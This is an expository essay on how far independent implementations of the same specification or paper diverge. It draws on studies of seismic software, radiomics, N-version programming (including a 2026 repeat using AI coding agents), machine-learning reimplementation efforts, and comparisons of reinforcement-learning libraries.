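Seismic software provided an unusually good natural experiment. Companies use it to search for oil and gas by processing the echoes of vibrations sent into the ground. Competing firms wrote their own programs and kept them secret, but much of the mathematics was public. Les Hatton and Andy Roberts compared nine of the packages in "How accurate is scientific software?" (1994), whose abstract Wilson (2021) quotes in *How Reliable is Scientific Software?*. All nine were in Fortran and received the same data and parameters. Their results diverged by about 1%, in average absolute difference, for every 4,000 lines of code.

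According to Hatton's later account, a typical package had about 750,000 lines, of which the test used perhaps 150,000. The data went through 14 published algorithms in sequence, and Hatton and Roberts compared the packages' outputs after each one. After the first step, which only reads and reformats the data, the outputs agreed to within 0.001%, about the limit of 32-bit arithmetic. By the fourth comparison point the spread was around 8%. Between the sixth and the tenth, where the heavy computation happens, it was 30 to 100%. It was around 100% when the data reached the geologist, and agreement had fallen from six significant figures to one. Hatton thought differences of this size could put a 20-million-dollar well in the wrong place.

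Hardware and compilers can't account for this, since the results of a single package run on different machines had agreed to four figures. Some of the faults were obvious, such as array-indexing errors that shifted data by one or two samples. Several times the researchers reported a discrepancy to a package's developers, who each time found a fault and removed the discrepancy by correcting it. The last step of the experiment works the same way, except that it changes the specification instead of the program.

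Hatton and Roberts also tested 20 algorithms with looser definitions, which differed somewhat from company to company. The packages disagreed two to seven times as much on these. Hatton took this to suggest that differences in specification add to the disagreement caused by faults. That inference is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't measure ambiguity alone, because some of the companies' differences were deliberate. Hatton also called the published algorithms unambiguous. The faults he and Roberts traced are consistent with that view, but they traced only some of the disagreement, and published mathematics can leave choices open, as Adam's does.

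When a specification states only the question, even the direction of the result can vary. Wilson describes a study by Martin Schweinsberg and 178 co-authors in which analysts tested the same two hypotheses on the same dataset but had to choose how to measure variables such as professional status. Some of the 29 resulting analyses produced significant effects in opposite directions. Researchers have since run similar experiments with AI agents as the analysts.

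### Closing the gaps on purpose

Zwanenburg, Vallières and colleagues (2020) carried out the last step on a large scale in *The Image Biomarker Standardization Initiative*. They work in radiomics, where researchers compute numbers from medical scans, such as the volume of a tumour or the roughness of its texture, to try to predict how a disease will develop. Twenty-five teams, each using its own software, calculated the same features from the same written definitions. The test image had only 80 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), so the organisers could work out most of the correct values by hand.

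Agreement on a value was weak if fewer than three teams had submitted the most common answer. At the first comparison, it was weak for 232 of 302 values (77%). About every four weeks after that, the organisers compared the numbers again, answered questions and rewrote the definitions, and the teams changed their programs. After two and a half years, agreement was weak for only two of 487 values.

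The causes included different ways of interpolating between voxels and different uses of the same name. Kurtosis, for example, describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are, but some programs use the same name for "excess kurtosis", which is lower by exactly 3. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3 in one program and 0 in another, and both are correct by their own definition. The teams never settled five of the 174 features. Four of these depend on fitting the smallest possible tilted box or ellipsoid around a tumour, and Zwanenburg and colleagues could not standardise the complex algorithms for this.

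This is strong evidence that seemingly exact formulas had left a lot unspecified. But the text and the programs changed together, and the study leader told teams when their values differed from the exact ones or from those of other teams. The fall from 77% to under 1% therefore reflects both gaps that the organisers closed and bugs that the teams fixed, so it is weak evidence of how well an outsider would do with the finished document.

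*Reliability and prognostic value of radiomic features* tested four radiomics programs on three groups of patients, after matching the programs' settings as far as possible. It measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variance that comes from differences between patients rather than between programs. Agreement was excellent (above 0.9) for only four of 17 features, including volume and mean intensity, and poor for six. Leaving out the one program that did not follow the new standard improved agreement markedly.

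Running two existing programs is sometimes enough to confirm a suspected gap in a specification. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) used language models to search a mobile-network standard for situations it does not cover, then tested those situations on two independently built open-source implementations, OAI and srsRAN. For example, the standard gives no rule for a request to release a data session that is not active. OAI responds by freeing one session, while srsRAN disconnects the device. Neither program breaks the standard, but an attacker could exploit the difference.

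### What agreement is worth

If OAI and srsRAN had behaved alike, the standard would still have had a gap, and a third implementation might have filled it differently. Agreement between implementations is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because small experiments miss uncommon readings. Suppose nine in ten implementers read a sentence one way and the tenth reads it another way. The probability that five independent teams all choose the common reading is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the experiment will probably find no ambiguity. The organiser would need 22 teams for a 90% chance of seeing the other reading at least once.

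Separately written programs can also fail on the same inputs, often because their programmers misread the description in the same way. Engineers call this common-mode failure. It is a serious problem for N-version programming, a method from the 1970s for making software more reliable. Several teams write the same program, the computer runs all the versions, and the majority decides the output. Some safety systems used a simpler form with two versions. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much.

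The benefit depends on the versions failing independently. If each of two programs fails on one input in a thousand, independence means that both fail on about one input in a million. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified missile interceptor. Each program read radar points, checked 15 geometric conditions (such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle), and decided whether to launch. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests.

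They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared all 241 outputs per input with those of a "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the student programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 inputs with shared failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine 936 times. By chance they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

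Four of the programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics but not at the limited precision of the comparison function. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed such faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry. They had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities, and they thought none of the shared faults came from the new version.

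That opinion is informed, but the organisers were judging their own document, and they did not give a second group a clearer version to see whether the shared faults went away. People have often suggested that a common specification causes common mistakes, but according to Shape of Code, there is no known published study that tested this. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the result, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, complaining of inaccurate statements about their work.

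Failures can coincide even if nobody communicates and nothing in the text is ambiguous, because some inputs are harder than others. Let p(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability p(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p

The first term on the right is the prediction under independence. The second is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose one input in a hundred is difficult, one program in ten fails on each difficult input, and no program fails on any other. Then each program fails on one input in a thousand on average, and if failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. The true rate is one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher. Researchers worked out the theory behind this argument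 around the time of the interceptor experiment.

### The same specification, forty years later

In June 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the interceptor experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They replaced the students with AI coding agents, systems in which a language model writes, runs and corrects a program. They combined five agent systems with 23 models and asked for each program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Every agent received the original specification word for word. Forty-eight programs passed the acceptance test and were then run on a million random inputs.

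Twenty-seven programs never failed, and the median number of failures was zero. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different languages hardly reduced these shared failures. Within each of the three languages, exactly 419 inputs made two or more programs fail, and many pairs of programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

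Ron and colleagues traced many of the failures to a few hard or ambiguous passages. Conditions 9 and 14 depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. With a limit of 6, the faulty programs wrongly report that the points don't fit. The specification is clear about this, so these failures came from a common mistake on a hard passage, not from a gap in the specification.

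Conditions 3 and 10 are closer to a gap in the specification. They require the program to compare an angle with a threshold near 180 degrees, and a programmer can measure the angle on the inside or the outside. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification's comparison function has a tolerance proportional to the size of the numbers, so borderline cases give different results. Ron and colleagues call this an ambiguity in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had blamed the programmers for a similar slip, comparing cosines. Whether such a case counts as a gap or a bug depends on how much numerical knowledge the reader expects an implementer to have.

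Majority voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while the majority vote of three programs failed on 131, averaged over all 17,296 possible groups. The benefit came largely from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting can't remove a fault that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. It is also the wrong tool for measuring ambiguity, because it discards the minority reading that the experiment is meant to find.

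*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) covered many more tasks. Twelve language models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. The study kept the programs that passed three basic tests and checked whether pairs of them failed the same remaining tests. On average, 65.9% of the pairs for a problem failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, the figure was 71.8%.

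Nogueira and colleagues chose contest problems because they have precise statements and one correct behaviour, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain most of these shared failures. Majority votes of five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was 24%. Changing the model made much more difference than changing the language or the prompt, so an experiment that uses agents as implementers should draw them from several models. None of the twelve models was among the largest frontier systems, and the stronger ones failed in more distinctive ways.

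Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, instead of the arrangement of the values in it. Someone counting disagreements could have mistaken these patterns for 16 separate readings of the problem, which is another reason to trace differences to their cause before counting them.

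### No answer key for a training run

All these experiments had a correct answer for each input, but machine learning usually doesn't. Knight and Leveson had their gold program, and the radiomics organisers had values they had worked out by hand. Nobody can look up what a correct PPO program should score on Atlantis. The score in the paper isn't necessarily correct, because it came from a program that may depart from the paper. Software testers call the difficulty of judging whether an output is correct the oracle problem. According to the review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), differential testing partly avoids this problem, because testers can treat any disagreement between two programs that should agree as a possible bug, without needing a full description of correct behaviour.

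But a disagreement between two programs doesn't show which one is wrong, or whether either is. Herbold and Tunkel (2022) met this problem in *Differential testing for machine learning*, when they compared standard classification methods across four widely used libraries, written by separate teams in different programming languages. No method had the same default settings in all four. After matching the settings by hand as far as the documentation allowed, they ran 696 comparisons on small, well-behaved datasets. In 65.6% of the comparisons, the two programs put at least one example in different classes. The difference in classes was statistically significant in only 9.6%, where chance alone would produce about 5%.

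Some of the disagreements involved deterministic methods, and even there Herbold and Tunkel often could not say which program was likely to be right. Two correct programs can find different but equally good answers. For example, if a wide gap separates two groups of points, many straight lines divide them perfectly, but the lines may classify a new point in the gap differently. The lenient test, which counts only significant differences in class, produces fewer false alarms but can miss bugs that change only a few predictions. Researchers who compare reinforcement-learning libraries face the same trade-off.

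Without correct answers, comparing programs also can't reveal an error they all share, known as a common-mode failure. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) checks test cases by whether several accepted programs agree, and calls the result "panel agreement, not semantic truth" because the programs may share hidden defects. Such a check would have missed the departure from the written PPO objective that the five language-model training programs shared.

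Some parts of a training program have a correct answer. An organiser can fix the parameters and the gradient, calculate one Adam update by hand and compare every team's program with it, which would catch a misplaced ε if the test included a very small gradient. Linear regression has an exact solution that a program's output should match. Testers can also use a metamorphic relation, which predicts how the output should change when the input does. For example, scaling up the loss should lengthen a plain gradient-descent step but barely change an Adam step. These checks can separate bugs from gaps in the description of the learning rule. But the score after a full training run also depends on the data, the schedule and the environment, and an organiser can judge it only from the spread between teams and the text they worked from.

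## How often can people rebuild a machine-learning result from the paper alone?

Having several teams rebuild the same paper takes a lot of work, so most of the evidence from machine learning comes from people who rebuilt many papers once each. The best-known example is Raff's *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019). Raff tried to implement 255 papers published from 1984 to 2017 without looking at the authors' code, and succeeded with 162 (63.5%).

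### One programmer, 255 papers

Raff began these attempts between 2012 and 2017, mostly to add algorithms to JSAT, his machine-learning library. Every paper proposed at least one new method. He used standard tools such as PyTorch but wrote the rest of the code himself. He excluded papers by people he knew well and papers whose released code he had seen before he succeeded. The second exclusion may raise the success rate, because a programmer is most likely to look at the code when stuck, and the paper is then excluded instead of counted as a failure.

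A paper counted as reproduced if Raff's program confirmed at least 75% of its claims. If a paper reported a speed-up of 700 times, he accepted 300, because the two have the same order of magnitude. In comparisons between methods, at least 90% of the new method's rankings had to match. As a last resort he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones, and he judged results such as generated images by eye. The 63.5% therefore mostly measures agreement on conclusions, the loosest of the four levels of sameness.

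Raff's 63.5% success rate also isn't quite a rate for the paper alone, because he emailed authors with questions about 50 of the papers. He succeeded with 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and with one of the 24 whose authors didn't. If all 22 would have failed without the replies, the rate would fall to 140 of 255, or 55%, so the rate without authors' help is between 55% and 63.5%. For some of the best-known algorithms, he could also consult lecture notes.

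### Which papers were easier to rebuild

Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and tested whether each was associated with successful reproduction. Ten were significant at the usual 5% threshold, compared with about one expected by chance alone. The table gives his counts for four of those ten and for released code, which had no significant association with success.

| Feature | Category | Rebuilt | Rate |
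|---|---|---|---|
| Readings needed to write the program | One | 45 of 45 | 100% |
| | Two or three | 70 of 78 | 90% |
| | Four or five | 33 of 57 | 58% |
| | Six or more | 14 of 75 | 19% |
| Pseudocode | None | 58 of 79 | 73% |
| | Terse list of steps | 23 of 57 | 40% |
| | Ordinary | 67 of 102 | 66% |
| | Close to real code | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| Hyperparameters | Given | 138 of 192 | 72% |
| | Partly given | 3 of 8 | 38% |
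| | Not given | 21 of 55 | 38% |
| Emphasis | Experiments | 66 of 80 | 83% |
| | Theory | 31 of 84 | 37% |
| | Both | 65 of 91 | 71% |
| Authors' code | Released | 92 of 136 | 68% |
| | Not released | 70 of 119 | 59% |

Readability has by far the strongest relationship with successful reimplementation, but Raff measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before he thought his program was complete. Readers have to go back to a paper that leaves out a step, so the gaps that caused a reimplementation to fail may also have made the paper score as less readable.

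The pseudocode result surprised Raff. He thinks terse lists of steps do badly because each step sends the reader to another part of the paper, and that a clear prose explanation can make pseudocode unnecessary. Papers with more equations per page did worse. The papers he needed to read only once had 2.25 equations per page, and the others had between 3.6 and 3.9. The equation result (p = 0.004) is weaker than the ones in the table. Neither it nor his finding that papers with more tables did better would remain significant after a strict correction for testing 26 features.

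The year of publication, an appendix, or a simplified example problem made no difference. Raff did not record why individual attempts failed. From memory, he lists ambiguous notation, missing steps, gradients left for readers to derive, and "minor" settings that turned out to matter. He rarely suspected that a published result was false.

### Time to success

One rebuild took Raff four and a half years of intermittent work. If he had stopped after four, he would have counted the paper as a failure, so a failure may only mean that nobody has succeeded yet. Raff (2021), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, therefore reanalysed his data with a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. The model is

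λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) · exp(β · x)

Here λ is the chance of succeeding on day t of an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, λ₀ is a baseline shared by all papers, x lists the paper's features and β their weights. Each feature multiplies the daily chance by a fixed factor, which was 4.46 for papers Raff needed to read only once and 0.27 for those he read six times or more. He interprets these figures as rebuilding 4.46 times faster and 3.70 times slower, which is exact only if the daily chance stays constant during an attempt.

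Raff could recover start and end dates for only 90 of his 162 successes. The median time for those was 53.5 days, but the average was 218.8 days because a few took years. These are calendar days, and he often worked on other things in between. He had no times for the 93 failures, so he assigned each of them the average. Using the median instead gave similar results. The analysis is useful for comparing papers, but it can't show how many of the failures would have succeeded with more work.

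In a more flexible version of the model, papers published after 2005 appeared to take progressively longer to rebuild, although the success rate did not change with the year. Papers with released code took less time, even though Raff had not looked at the code. He suspects that he tried harder when the authors seemed confident enough to release their code.

### Papers with data, and papers with data and code

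Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, started with the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight that needed unavailable data or special hardware. Of the remaining 22, seven came with code and data and 15 with data only. The team spent at most 40 hours trying to reproduce each paper and did not contact the authors.

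The team fully or partly reproduced six of the seven papers with code and data (86%), but only five of the 15 with data alone (33%). With so few papers, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. When the team had the original code, they were mostly rerunning a program, so only the 33% measures how often they could rebuild a result from the paper. AI agents also do much worse when no code is available, according to *RECLAIM* (2026).

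The 33% success rate depends on a generous definition, because a paper counted as a partial success if a single experiment agreed with the original. For one of the five successes, the team finished about eight of the paper's 68 experiments and matched one. Only one of the 15 papers was a full success.

In seven of the ten failures, the team ran out of time. They had finished at least one experiment in four of these, and none of the finished experiments matched the published results. They gave up on two more papers because the text did not contain enough information. For the last paper, they finished both experiments and neither matched. The team's 40-hour limit therefore explains much of the difference from Raff, whose successes often took months.

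Gundersen and colleagues also recorded every problem they met in the 22 papers. Ambiguous descriptions of the method, the experiment or the implementation made up 24 of the 69 problems, and 12 papers described the implementation ambiguously. But ambiguity was only slightly more common in the papers they failed to reproduce, which had about 15 of the 24 cases. Problems with data were more closely tied to failure. The dataset available online differed from the one in the paper in five cases, and four papers did not explain how they split the data for training and testing. The team reproduced none of these papers. Missing hyperparameters, which went with failure in Raff's study, were slightly more common among the papers the team did reproduce, but there were only six cases, too few to contradict Raff's results from 255 papers.

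### What the unpublished details of a parser were worth

A success rate does not show how much the missing information changed the result. Bikel measured this for the parser that Michael Collins published in the late 1990s. A parser works out the grammatical structure of a sentence and draws it as a tree. As Collins describes it, the program treats a tree as a sequence of decisions and multiplies their probabilities to get the tree's probability.

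Bikel (2004), in *Intricacies of Collins' Parsing Model*, started from Collins's doctoral thesis and implemented everything in it, but his parser scored clearly lower than the original. He eventually found more than 30 unpublished details. With all of them his parser scored 90.01, against 89.97 for Collins's own program. The score, called the F-measure, combines the share of the parser's phrases that are correct with the share of the correct phrases that it finds. Bikel then removed or changed the details:

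| Version of the parser | F-measure | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| All details | 90.01 | |
| Published details only | 88.91 | +11.0% |
| Separate word estimates for left and right | 89.28 | +7.3% |
| No rule about commas | 89.66 | +3.5% |
| Search ten times as wide | 90.02 | −0.1% |
| Simpler handling of rare words | 90.08 | −0.7% |

Together, the unpublished details reduced the error about as much as some of the ideas Collins had published. For example, removing one published feature, which tracks what kinds of phrase a word still needs, raised the error by 7.6%.

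Most of the loss came from how the parser estimates a word's probability when it has too few examples of the word in its full context. It falls back on a simpler estimate, the probability of the word given its part of speech. According to the thesis, the parser makes this estimate separately for words to the left and to the right of a phrase's main word, but Collins's program pooled the two. This mattered because Bikel's parser fell back on the simple estimate for 87% of the word probabilities it looked up. The thesis also misstated the width of the parser's search by a factor of ten, but that hardly mattered.

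Bikel's reimplementation was only partly independent, because he found the details by reverse engineering, talking to Collins and looking at his code. The score of 88.91 also reflects only one reading of the thesis, by someone who knew those details. It is still good evidence of a gap in the specification, because the same programmer closed the difference by adding information. Other researchers had also fallen short. Daniel Gildea's rebuild of a simpler version of the model had about 16.7% more error than the original.

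Gildea's incomplete rebuild missed the published score, but its main finding held up. When he removed the parser's statistics about pairs of words, which researchers thought were important, the parser lost little accuracy. Bikel repeated this on the complete parser, which lost only 0.3 points. An incomplete rebuild can therefore still support a correct conclusion about the method.

### A learning rule based on timing

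Pauli, Weidel and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducing Polychronization*, rebuilt a model from computational neuroscience. It simulates 1,000 neurons that send each other brief pulses, called spikes, with delays of up to 20 milliseconds. Under its learning rule, a connection grows stronger if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires shortly after. Eugene Izhikevich, who designed the model, reported that thousands of groups of neurons formed, each firing in its own precise time pattern.

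Pauli and colleagues ran Izhikevich's published code and found 4,305 groups. They then used both the article and the code to write their own version in NEST, a standard simulator that they help to develop. In ten runs with different seeds, they found five groups.

Pauli and colleagues traced most of the difference to four choices in the neurons and their connections. The first was which spikes the learning rule pairs. Suppose a sender fires at 0 and 10 milliseconds and the receiver fires at 15. Under the published rule, a pair of spikes 5 milliseconds apart strengthens the connection by 0.078 millivolts, and a pair 15 milliseconds apart by 0.047. Izhikevich's program counted only the nearest pair, which gives 0.078. NEST counts every pair by default, which gives 0.125. The two programs agree on any single pair, so a test with one spike from each neuron would miss the difference. But when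 Pauli and colleagues later changed only this choice in a working version, they never found more than 11 groups.

The other three choices were whether a spike takes effect at the start or end of a time step, whether strengthening or weakening comes first when two neurons fire together, and when to shrink the stored changes before adding them to the connection strength. Izhikevich's own C++ and MATLAB programs differed on the last choice.

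After Pauli and colleagues matched all four, the two simulations agreed for hours of simulated time and then drifted apart because of rounding. For example, one program computed 0.04v² + 5v and the other (0.04v + 5)v, which are equal in exact arithmetic. Once they put every operation in the same order, the simulations agreed spike for spike.

They ran this exact copy with 100 different seeds. In 87 runs the network settled into a rhythm of about 60 cycles per second, as in the original article. In the other 13 it settled into a rhythm of about 40, which the article did not mention. They then wrote a more conventional version that kept the concepts and the time step but used different random choices and standard formulas. Its plots looked much like the original's, but only 14 of its 100 runs settled into the faster rhythm, and the rest settled into the slower one. Pauli and colleagues did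 not find out why. Someone who ran either version once could easily have missed this difference.

### Could the rebuilder be at fault?

A failed rebuild may show only that the rebuilder lacked skill or patience. Raff's own record supports this. He reproduced 27 of 28 deep-learning papers, but none of the six on Bayesian methods or the four on fairness, and he doesn't believe those fields are irreproducible. In The Gradient, he calls his overall success rate a lower bound, since other people might succeed where he failed. Gundersen and colleagues think the rate is probably too high, because a programmer who has written many related methods can fill gaps from experience. Both could be right, since a newcomer would likely succeed less often than Raff, while the share of papers that somebody could rebuild is likely higher than his rate.

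Raff's later attempts did not succeed significantly more often than his earlier ones. This is only weak evidence against a large effect of practice, because he may have moved on to harder papers. The effect of authors' replies is more striking, because the same programmer worked with and without them, but who replied was not random. Authors who answer email may also write clearer papers, and Raff notes that a reply may have motivated him to keep going.

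The close-up cases are better evidence against the objection that failed reimplementations reflect a lack of skill. Both Bikel and Pauli's team were experts, and each fell short of the original results until they added specific details. *ReproBridge* (2026) also separated skill from information by giving the same four AI agents better-prepared materials, including code. Their success rates rose by 5.5 to 23.2 percentage points.

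Neither Raff nor Gundersen and colleagues gave the same paper to several independent rebuilders, so their data can't show whether two people would fail on the same papers. If a competent programmer fails on a clear paper three times in ten, three independent programmers would all fail about 3% of the time, so a failure by all three would suggest a problem with the paper. It still wouldn't prove a gap in the specification, because some methods are hard to program even when well described.

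### What a successful rebuild shows

A successful rebuild shows that at least one program fitting the description produces the result, and that a reader could write it without the original code. This makes it unlikely that the result came from a bug in the original program. A successful rebuild doesn't show that other readers would write the same program.

A rebuild can succeed even when the paper leaves out details, because the rebuilder knows the published score. Suppose a paper leaves three choices open, each with two options, which allows eight possible programs. If the first scores too low, the rebuilder can try the others until one matches, so the rebuild succeeds even if only one of the eight works. Raff suspects that tables help because they give the reader an exact number to aim for. If so, the published scores made up for some of what the description lacked.

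A loose standard of success can also hide large gaps in a paper's description. Without the unpublished details, Bikel's parser scored 88.91 against Collins's 89.97, well within the 10% that Raff accepted as a last resort. On that criterion alone, Collins's thesis would count as reproducible, although it omitted details that improved the score more than some of its published ideas did.

An exact match can also reproduce the original's mistakes. Izhikevich's program advanced in one-millisecond steps, so neurons could only fire at whole milliseconds, which made them fire together more often. When Pauli and colleagues shortened the step to a tenth of a millisecond and adjusted the connections to compensate, the number of groups fell from about 4,300 to 151. The count also depended on an arbitrary rule that a group must contain a chain of at least seven neurons. With a minimum of five, the original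 data gave 27,116 groups, and with a minimum of ten, 608.

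## How far apart are separate implementations of the same reinforcement-learning algorithm?

A single reimplementation of a paper can't show how much several would differ. Reinforcement learning comes closer to showing this, because many libraries have their own program for each popular algorithm that researchers can compare. Differences also tend to grow in this field because an agent's actions determine which data it learns from, so two programs that diverge slightly at the start soon train on different data.

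### Three versions of TRPO

The best-known early comparison is in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017). It tested three implementations of Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the original code, the rllab library's version and OpenAI's Baselines version. TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, limits how far each update may change the policy. The tests used two simulated robotics tasks, HalfCheetah, which rewards a two-legged figure for running, and Hopper, which rewards a one-legged figure for hopping. Each implementation used the same settings and the same five seeds, and trained for two million steps. The table gives the average total reward per episode, with its standard error.

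| TRPO program | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1939 ± 140 | 2674 ± 227 |
| rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1303 ± 89 |
| Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2828 ± 70 |

A standard error shows roughly how far an average of five runs is likely to be from the average of very many runs. On HalfCheetah the original code beat Baselines by 1,734 points, about six times the standard error of the difference, so luck is not a plausible explanation. rllab's lead over Baselines was only about 1.5 times its standard error and could be due to chance. Baselines came last on HalfCheetah but had the highest average on Hopper, so the program probably wasn't simply broken.

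The programs for Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) differed about as much. On HalfCheetah, the Baselines version averaged 4198 ± 606, one from rllabplusplus 2771 ± 535 and one from rllab 1573 ± 385. Henderson and colleagues list the same default configuration in a second table, where rllabplusplus has 1717 and rllab 1095. With five runs, differences of that size between the tables could be due to chance, but the three programs rank in the same order in both.

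Henderson and colleagues also ran one TRPO program ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups differed significantly (p = 0.0016). The p-value may be too low if the test counted neighbouring points on a curve as separate observations, but the experiment is a good reason to distrust small gaps between averages of five runs.

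The TRPO programs still differed when given the same settings, because users can match only the settings that a program exposes. For example, the programs used different optimizers to train the value function, the agent's estimate of future reward.

### Five libraries and 56 games

The Atlantis result came from a much larger test. Hundal and colleagues first checked whether researchers treat implementations as interchangeable. They found 23 papers that did, either by using a version other than the original or by switching between versions within one study. Sixteen were from two leading 2023 conferences, NeurIPS and ICML.

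They then compared the PPO programs from five libraries: Baselines, Stable Baselines3, CleanRL (which keeps each algorithm in a single file), RLlib (which is designed for training on many machines) and Tianshou. They trained each program five times on each of 56 Atari games, for a total of 1,400 runs. The whole study took about 10,000 hours of graphics-processor time. Every program used the original's hyperparameters, but Hundal and colleagues left out a memory layer to speed up training.

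Raw Atari scores are hard to combine, because a game of Pong ends at 21 points while Atlantis scores can reach the millions. Hundal and colleagues therefore used the human-normalised score:

score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)

Here "program" is the average reward over the last 100 training episodes, and "human" is a professional tester's average reward. If random play earns 200 points and the human earns 1,200, a program that earns 700 scores 0.5. A score above 1 counts as superhuman.

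They estimated uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap, which randomly draws five scores from each game's five runs, allowing repeats, and recomputes the result across all 56 games. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Pooling the games makes it possible to use only five runs on each.

Hundal and colleagues also estimated the probability that library X beats library Y on a randomly chosen game. With five runs each, there are 25 pairs of runs to compare. If X wins 15 of them, its probability of improvement on that game is 0.6. Ties count as half a win, and the final figure is the average over all games. The team called X better than Y if the interval around this average lay entirely above 0.5 and its upper end exceeded 0.75.

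Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines reached superhuman scores in half of their runs, while RLlib and Tianshou did so in less than 15%. Each of the first three outperformed RLlib and Tianshou on both criteria, and the three performed about equally well.

But this kind of average can hide large differences on single games. Suppose two programs are equal on 55 games and one wins every pairing on Atlantis. Its average probability of improvement rises only from 0.5 to 0.509, even if it scores twice as much there. Winning every pairing on nine games would raise it to 0.58. Hundal and colleagues therefore also tested each game separately and found nine on which the three strong programs differed significantly:

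| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines with frame limit | p-value with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 | 0.09 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 | 0.000000003 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 | 0.11 |
| Gopher | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 5,086 | 0.006 |
| Krull | 10,370 | 9,589 | 9,536 | 9,654 | 0.04 |
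| Robotank | 19.8 | 9.5 | 13.9 | 12.7 | 0.01 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 | 1.00 |
| Video Pinball | 37,963 | 55,678 | 48,812 | 72,581 | 0.03 |
| Zaxxon | 10,241 | 5,548 | 6,025 | 6,686 | 0.008 |

The p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce differences this large, and a strict correction for 56 tests would require a value below 0.0009. Four of the original nine differences meet that threshold: Atlantis, Chopper Command, Double Dunk and Krull. When Baselines has the same frame limit as the others, only Chopper Command does.

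The programs may also differ on the other games, because five runs can be too few to detect even a large difference. On Yars' Revenge, CleanRL averaged 43,312 and Stable Baselines3 22,769, but the runs varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). Some researchers save computing time by testing only a recommended subset of five representative games, but according to Hundal and colleagues, any such subset would have missed six of the nine differences.

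### The search for causes

To find out why the strong programs differed, Hundal and colleagues read the source code, removed one difference at a time and trained again. The frame limit behind the Atlantis gap also explained the gaps on Double Dunk and Tennis. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL used the game library Gymnasium, which set this limit by default, while Baselines used its predecessor, Gym, which let games run longer. Longer games raised the score of Baselines on Atlantis but lowered it on Double Dunk and Tennis, perhaps because a losing agent had more time to lose points. A time limit affects both the score an agent gets at a given level of skill and the data it trains on, and the experiment did not separate these effects.

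hexonfox (2024), in *Possible inconsistencies with the PPO implementation*, reported the same nine games to CleanRL's developers and called the missing limit a bug in Baselines, because the benchmark's own specification sets the limit at 108,000 frames. Measured against the benchmark, the original program was the one that departed from the rules.

Baselines averaged gradients over several processes, and the other two implementations did not. Like gradient clipping, this averaging explained none of the differences, which remained when Hundal and colleagues switched it off.

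The averages give some hints about the six remaining games. On Chopper Command, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL agree, while Baselines scores about a sixth as much. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL both use Gymnasium, so the difference may come from the game software rather than PPO, though Hundal and colleagues did not test this. On Gopher, Krull, Robotank and Zaxxon, Stable Baselines3 differs from the other two.

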